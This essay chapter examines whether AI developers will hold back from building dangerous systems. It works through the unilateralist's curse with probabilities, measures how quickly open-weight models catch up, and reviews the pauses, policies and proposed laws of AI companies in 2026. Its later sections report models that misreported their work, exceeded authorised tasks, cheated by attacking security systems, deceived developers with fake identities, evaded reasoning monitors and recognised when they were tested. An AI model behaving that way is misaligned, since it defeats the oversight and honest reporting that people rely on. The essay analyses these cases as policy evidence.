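*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes what discourages drug companies from cutting corners to beat their rivals. A company must test a drug extensively and win approval before selling it. If it cuts corners, it risks rejection, enormous damages claims and the loss of its reputation. Patients and doctors strongly prefer drugs with a proven record, and insurers add to the pressure. A company that rushes a poorly tested drug gains little on its rivals, because the regulator will not let it sell the drug.

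According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Ford was losing ground to imported cars in the 1960s, and its president was fond of saying that "Safety doesn't sell." Drivers could compare prices and styling much more easily than they could judge how a car would behave in a crash. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI customers struggle to assess how safe a system is and may care more about its features. It adds that most uses of AI need little or no official approval.

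The drug industry shows that competing companies can be careful when they all face the same demanding rules, which is also when the companies in Gan's model slow down. It is weaker evidence that companies would be careful without such rules. A careful drug company also does not usually have to fear that a competitor's bad medicine will destroy it. But in the models of Armstrong, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Gan, one developer's disaster ruins them all, so a company that takes precautions may still lose everything because a rival did not.

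## Why the least cautious builder matters most

Companies in a race take risks to win, or because they fear what a rival would do if it won. But the coverage premise, that everyone able to build a dangerous system will see the danger and hold back, can fail even when nobody is racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and judge honestly whether a project would serve it. If any member can carry out the project alone, it will happen whenever the most optimistic one approves, even if everyone else is against it. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of such a group to go ahead with too many bad projects.

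One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin acted.

### How one mistaken judgement becomes likely

Suppose a system is too dangerous to deploy, and each builder has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If *N* builders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

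1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each builder independently has an error rate *p* of 10%, the chance that at least one of them errs is 10% with one builder, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. To keep that chance at 10% with twenty builders, each would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

Bostrom and his co-authors derive *p* from a simple model. Each builder's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the builder goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a project with a true value of −1.28 will look worthwhile to 10% of builders. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so their average is about right. But the project goes ahead if even one estimate is above zero, and the more builders there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the true value. Auctions have the same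 problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

Real builders differ in how careful they are. Suppose four builders each have a 2% chance of approving a dangerous system and a fifth has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one approves it is 63%. If the four careful builders never made a mistake, that chance would fall only to 60%, but if the careless one halved its error rate to 30%, the chance would fall to 35%.

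Builders' errors are also unlikely to be independent. The table shows how this changes the result for a system that each builder alone has a 10% chance of approving. It also shows what happens if the builders pool their estimates and all act on the average.

| Chance that someone deploys the dangerous system | 1 builder | 5 builders | 20 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with independent errors | 10% | 41% | 88% |
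| Each decides alone, and half the variation in their errors is shared | 10% | 29% | 52% |
| Each decides alone, and all make the same error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They pool their estimates, with independent errors | 10% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| They pool their estimates, and half the variation in their errors is shared | 10% | 5% | 4% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make pooling results less useful. Five builders with independent errors can correct one another almost completely. If they all rely on a test that misses the same hidden fault, comparing results will make them more confident without revealing the fault.

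Pooling can also be hard to arrange. Builders may not know who else is working on a similar system, and explaining exactly why a method is dangerous may teach others to use it. People often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

### How careful builders would adjust

A sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse by bidding less than the item seems to be worth. Similarly, a builder who can't consult the others can ask what it would mean to be the only one who thinks a system is safe. The builder's decision matters only in that case, because if anyone else goes ahead, the system will exist anyway. And if everyone else has judged the system unsafe, the builder has probably overestimated its safety.

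In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example, each of two builders should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at above 0.54. With four builders, the threshold rises to 1. If all four used a threshold of zero, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would deploy the dangerous system in the table. With a threshold of 1, the chance is about 4%. They would lose little by using the stricter threshold, because a project as beneficial as this one is harmful would still have a 98% chance of going ahead.

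Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that each builder would keep to the stricter limit if all the builders had the same preferences, were equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and could not communicate. Under those conditions, the best strategy for all of them to share is also an equilibrium. Because the builders are identical, a slight change in one builder's strategy has the same effect as a change one *n*th as large by all *n* builders. No small change by the whole group would improve on the best shared strategy, so no change by one builder can either.

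Builders with the same preferences would therefore not need anyone to enforce their caution. But AI companies have different preferences, since each wants the profits for itself. If one of the four builders kept using zero as its limit, the chance of deploying the dangerous system would rise from 4% to 13%.

Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can make this calculation reliably, partly because it requires knowing how many others could act. They propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to offset the curse. People can follow it by deferring to existing laws, by holding a majority vote among everyone able to act, or by guessing how such a vote would go. They can still argue for the project as long as they don't carry it out. In the model, a majority of five builders with independent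 errors would vote for the dangerous system only 0.9% of the time.

The molecular biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 waited for a joint conference before deciding which experiments to allow. AI builders would find it harder to decide jointly. Deferring to national laws would recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to permit it. A vote among those able to build a system would be skewed towards building it, since people who thought it a bad idea would not have acquired the ability. A vote would also do little to stop a builder who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

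### When acting alone does good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied those around them have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already face enough pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, and that a general duty to defer would slow progress almost everywhere. It recommends arguing instead from the specific harm a project might do.

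In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They suggested that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures. Or scholars may once have been so deferential that the curse was a useful correction. Humanity may also have been lucky. If the many decisions to pursue science and invention were one large bet on progress, its success is weak evidence that the bet was wise. Only the second explanation gives a reason to leave the curse in place, and only where people are still too deferential.

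People in AI seem to defer too much to prevailing opinion only rarely, so mavericks have little to correct. Galileo's inquiries brought him before the Inquisition, while LeCun's unconventional approach attracted investors. Most mavericks who fail also leave other people free to try something else. The unilateralist's curse is more serious when the harm can't be undone, which may be true of a catastrophe caused by AI.

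Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often make the curse harmless. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further development, because later testing exists to catch such problems. He thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three.

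Conformity can also be dangerous. The 2013 paper points out that norms that help groups act together also help cartels of mafia bosses. AI companies that learned to defer to one another about safety might use the same habit to keep out competitors, which would confirm LeCun's fears about regulatory capture.

### How quickly others catch up

The coverage premise is easiest to satisfy when very few organisations can build a system, but even at the frontier there are several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their results on 38 benchmarks. The ten best models came from several companies and were so close together that the leading developers were probably only a few months apart.

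Open-weight models show how soon the ability spreads further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

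The estimates also depend on the test. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity gap at more than half a year in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests more easily, so public scores may make open models look more capable than they are.

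These lags limit what a company achieves by holding back a model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese company Zhipu had released a model with similarly strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of two other recent open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

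Anthropic's restraint still helped the defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to comparable models. But nobody could have counted on that restraint to keep such a model out of attackers' hands for long.

Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed about sixfold each year. At that rate, if computing prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 million in a year and $5 million in three years. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold. If the true rate were twofold, the same run would cost $125 million after three years. Other builders also have to learn the better methods, which companies may keep secret.

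As costs fall, more organisations can afford to build a given system. Suppose five can build a particular dangerous system now, and the number doubles every year. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, the chance that at least one does so rises from 41% now to 65% after one year and 88% after two.

### Why the leaders still matter

Chips and money remain concentrated in a few firms, which supports the coverage premise. Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software non-profit Mozilla lists a set-up for running it that uses at least 64 specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla describes such a model as open but not runnable by most people who hold a copy. But people can rent computing power, so far more of them can afford to run a dangerous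 model than to train one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

The leaders also earn most of the money. Tom's Hardware reports that closed providers took 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. That revenue helps pay for the next generation of models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If open developers can't earn enough to pay for larger training runs, their models could fall further behind.

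The followers also depend on the leaders' models. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that Kimi K3's developer trained it partly by distillation, using outputs from Claude, a stronger model, as training material. The measured lags of three to seven months come from a period when the leaders kept advancing and selling access to their models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would lose this help and have to solve more problems themselves, so they might take much longer to build what the leaders had declined to build.

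The coverage premise is more plausible for the first few months after a dangerous system becomes possible than for the following years. At first, a handful of executives and officials might be able to prevent the system from being built. As methods and chips improve, more people have to agree not to build it.

### One safe system does not stop an unsafe one

Learning to build AI safely may not remove the need for restraint, because one safe system does not prevent someone else from building a dangerous one. In *The second system problem*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight assumes that AI is dangerous by default but that a careful builder can make it safe. Dynomight imagines a careful person who solves this very difficult problem and builds a harmless AI. A careless person then admires it and builds another without the same precautions, and everyone dies.

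A published safety method would help builders willing to use it, and it might become so cheap and convenient that nearly everyone did. In the earlier example with four careful builders and a careless one, persuading the careless builder to adopt it would remove most of the danger. But if the method makes a system slower, weaker or more expensive, some builders will have a reason to leave it out.

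The first builder could also create a guardian, an AI that protects people from dangerous ones. Dynomight points out that many ways of making an AI safe would make it a poor guardian. An AI that only answers questions can't stop one that acts, and one sealed off from the world can't keep another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. To be effective, a guardian might need to control weapons and monitor the whole world. It would then have to prevent anyone else from building a new AI or stay too far ahead for anyone to catch up, unless safe systems happen to be as capable as unsafe ones. Preventing anyone else from building a new AI would require people to trust one system, and whoever built it, with enormous power.

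A first system that guards against later ones without controlling the world is easier to imagine. The defenders who used Mythos to find software vulnerabilities left later models with fewer weaknesses to exploit, though they did not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. This kind of defence works when people can repair weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones.

### Banning dangerous AI or preparing for it

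Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, want an international ban on building artificial superintelligence. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject a single international project as an alternative. They argue that nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely, and that a group of alchemists is no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist. Even a joint project, they say, would need a ban everywhere else to give it time. They want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but recommend first investing in ways to make adult humans more intelligent.

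A ban addresses the weakness of the coverage premise, because it doesn't rely on every builder's judgement. But countries would have to agree to it, and the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If every capable country must ratify a treaty, the one that likes it least can block it. A ban that exempted the objectors would leave them free to build.

Better methods would also make a ban harder to enforce. Suppose governments prohibited training runs above a certain amount of computing power. If the power needed for a dangerous system fell sixfold each year, they would have to lower the limit by a factor of about 200 within three years to keep the same protection. A ban that also covered research into better methods might slow the fall in the power needed, but it would restrict far more people.

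Even a ban that some builders evade could be worth having. In the simple model, reducing the number of builders from twenty to five cuts the chance of a mistaken deployment from 88% to 41%. Yudkowsky and Soares would find this less reassuring than most people would, because they think one superintelligent AI would be enough to kill everyone.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urging governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

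Resilience reduces the harm a dangerous system can do, whoever builds it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per affected release. Delivering updates sooner would reduce that danger without the cooperation of GLM-5.3's developer or anyone who had downloaded the model. For harms that society can survive, resilience may help about as much as a ban. If the chance of a mistaken deployment is 88%, halving the damage reduces the expected harm about as much as cutting that chance to 41%.

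This arithmetic does not apply to a system that could defeat each new defence. Dynomight imagines humanity splitting into isolated groups so that no engineered virus could reach everyone, and an AI then designing a virus that birds could carry. Kapoor and his co-authors expect people to have time to adapt, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure to be the last. Someone unsure who is right could support both a ban on superintelligence and faster security updates, because the two don't conflict.

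## What AI companies have done when they saw danger

In 2026 the leading AI companies found serious faults in their own models while rivals were close behind and a great deal of money was at stake. If the motive premise is true, they should have held back, and they often did, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying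 within its authority and on reporting its work to users. The Free Press Journal reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the faults, because a model that rarely gives up will more often meet a restriction and look for a way past it.

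OpenAI decided by itself to scrap Astra 6.1. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but calls it "idiotic" to rely on AI companies to keep choosing this way. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and companies further behind have an even stronger reason to ignore safety concerns. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but points out that investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models.

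The case supports the argument that builders will hold back. OpenAI found the faults before release and gave up an important launch the day before its annual developer conference, though no law required it to. But the faults also made the model a worse product, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold back. A harder test of the motive premise is a model that is dangerous because of an ability customers would pay for.

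### A dangerous ability that customers wanted

OpenAI had faced that test a few weeks earlier with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities were "critical", the highest level in its safety framework. It slowed the model's development and expanded testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities.

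By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that the model had reached the critical level. It explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

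Whether this was careful enough depends on how well the safeguards and tests worked. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, based on July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, cheated in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Jackson reports that Britain's AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers, or posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

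The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tests were different. AISI noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, though the model also attacked targets it had described as real. By then the model had been on sale for more than three weeks.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI did not discard GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson, the company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about two to seven weeks later than customers would have received an update under the original plan. The release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

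Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra. On most alignment tests the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI rated the model's capacity to help improve AI as high, a first among the models it had released, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

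These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI had fixed since the cancelled version. They suggest that the company judges a new model partly by whether it behaves worse than the last one. That standard catches sudden deterioration, as it did in September, but is less useful against a gradual rise in danger, because a more capable model can do more harm even if it misbehaves no more often than its predecessor. Mowshowitz adds that good scores become less informative as models grow more aware of tests, so he reads unchanged scores as a sign that safety is getting worse.

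### Pausing the training itself

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers by cancelling it, but it had already built the model. Declining to build a dangerous AI requires an earlier decision, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made some such decisions in 2026.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it had checked each kind of work. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and restarted it on August 28. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

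Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. In late September, after more incidents, the company again halted training of its top models on tasks that used external tools. Bloomberg reports that training resumed after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July.

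In November Anthropic postponed the start of its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computing clusters that would make its models harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that a six-week delay was substantial when leading American companies were often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half the 93-day lag that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models.

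This comes closer than the other cases to the early restraint that Pinker and LeCun expect, and it may not have hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But Anthropic only postponed the training run. OpenAI's pauses were also meant to make training safer, and each time the company resumed once it thought it had succeeded.

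Companies have also delayed or restricted finished models because of risks from the way they planned to release them. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests, because the company could not recall the weights after release. OpenAI released the model the following month. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos is another example.

Some newer models may never be released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that the next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. The companies were considering keeping future models inside their laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but had not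 adopted either as a general policy.

Keeping a model in the laboratory would protect the public from misuse by customers, but Anthropic told Axios that it would not remove the risk. It might even make a dangerous model harder to give up. A research version of Claude had just helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company with a model this capable has strong reasons to keep using it for its own research, including research on the next model.

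### When the companies promise to stop

Companies also publish frameworks describing what they will do if their models become dangerous. These promises matter because people seem to hold back more readily when they have agreed on a limit beforehand.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The commitment remained in later revisions of the policy until February 2026.

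Anthropic then rewrote the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

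An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
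| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close, and their safety measures are weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

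The last row follows from the other three, and it describes the situation in which a promise would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It paused training in the summer and postponed it in November, so it has sometimes done more than it promised. But outsiders can't count on a pause the company has only said it would consider.

OpenAI has a similar exception. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it said it would deploy a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 it added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly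 admit the adjustment, and that it would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

A rival's recklessness could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards, though not automatically. In August 2026 the framework instead required stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level, and OpenAI slowed Astra even while Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also concluded that month that the original framework, written mostly in 2023, was obsolete for systems that could hack on their own. OpenAI has since added safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

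Google DeepMind added a condition about rivals to its safety policy before Anthropic did. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company said it would pause further development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 revision, it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

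The three companies have all written into their policies that their level of caution may depend on what others do. Pinker and LeCun use the motive premise without this condition.

### Why the companies ask for common rules

A company that will hold back only if its rivals do has a reason to ask for rules that bind them all. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and promised to help work out how. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

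Amodei borrowed the phrase for an essay in September. He proposed that companies give evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while still restricting exports of advanced chips. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for anyone else.

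On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI and, more generally, control the pace of frontier AI development. Mathur reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

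Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". This is the motive premise, but it applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible. A company might keep building at a considerable risk of catastrophe without ever reaching that conclusion.

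He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals by example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm, because Anthropic's staying near the front encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

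Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that common standards would let companies keep developing AI without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. They said that OpenAI had lost ground by pausing, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In Gan's model of this problem, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

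Companies would need a shared way to measure progress before they could agree to limit it. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot check them because they depend on the company's private code. OpenAI also did not settle how anyone would enforce the limits. In October, Anthropic had promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

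### Regulatory capture and the antitrust lawsuit

Critics suspect that the companies want rules for their own benefit. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". LeCun has expressed the same fear. A company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars can easily afford audits and embedded evaluators, whose cost might ruin a small competitor. Rules on speed could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up with the leaders.

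The effect of rules depends largely on whom they cover. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leading companies first. A common rule could still be useful even if those companies are acting out of self-interest. In Gan's model, companies benefit from a common rule because it protects them from one another.

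A better reason for suspicion is that companies may ask for strong rules in public and weaker ones in private. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

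AI companies that agree to slow development without a law requiring it also risk violating competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow talks about safety, while Altman said such work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A company can still stop alone, but until the law is clearer, it takes a legal risk if it offers to stop only if its rivals do too.

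### A voluntary accord and three unfinished bills

The US government's main response so far has been to ask the companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other people's systems.
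2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The accord could make bad news more likely to reach the people in charge, which it failed to do at Morton Thiokol and NASA. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor who reported directly to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

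The accord imposes no penalties on a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It also doesn't limit the speed of development or specify a level of danger at which a company must stop. It does mention that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

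Congress has not passed one. As of December 4, 2026, it was considering three major proposals, which Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
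- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Eighteen months is a long time at the 2026 pace of AI development. OpenAI took less than three months to release GPT-6 Astra, cancel its successor and release another model.

### Staff who left

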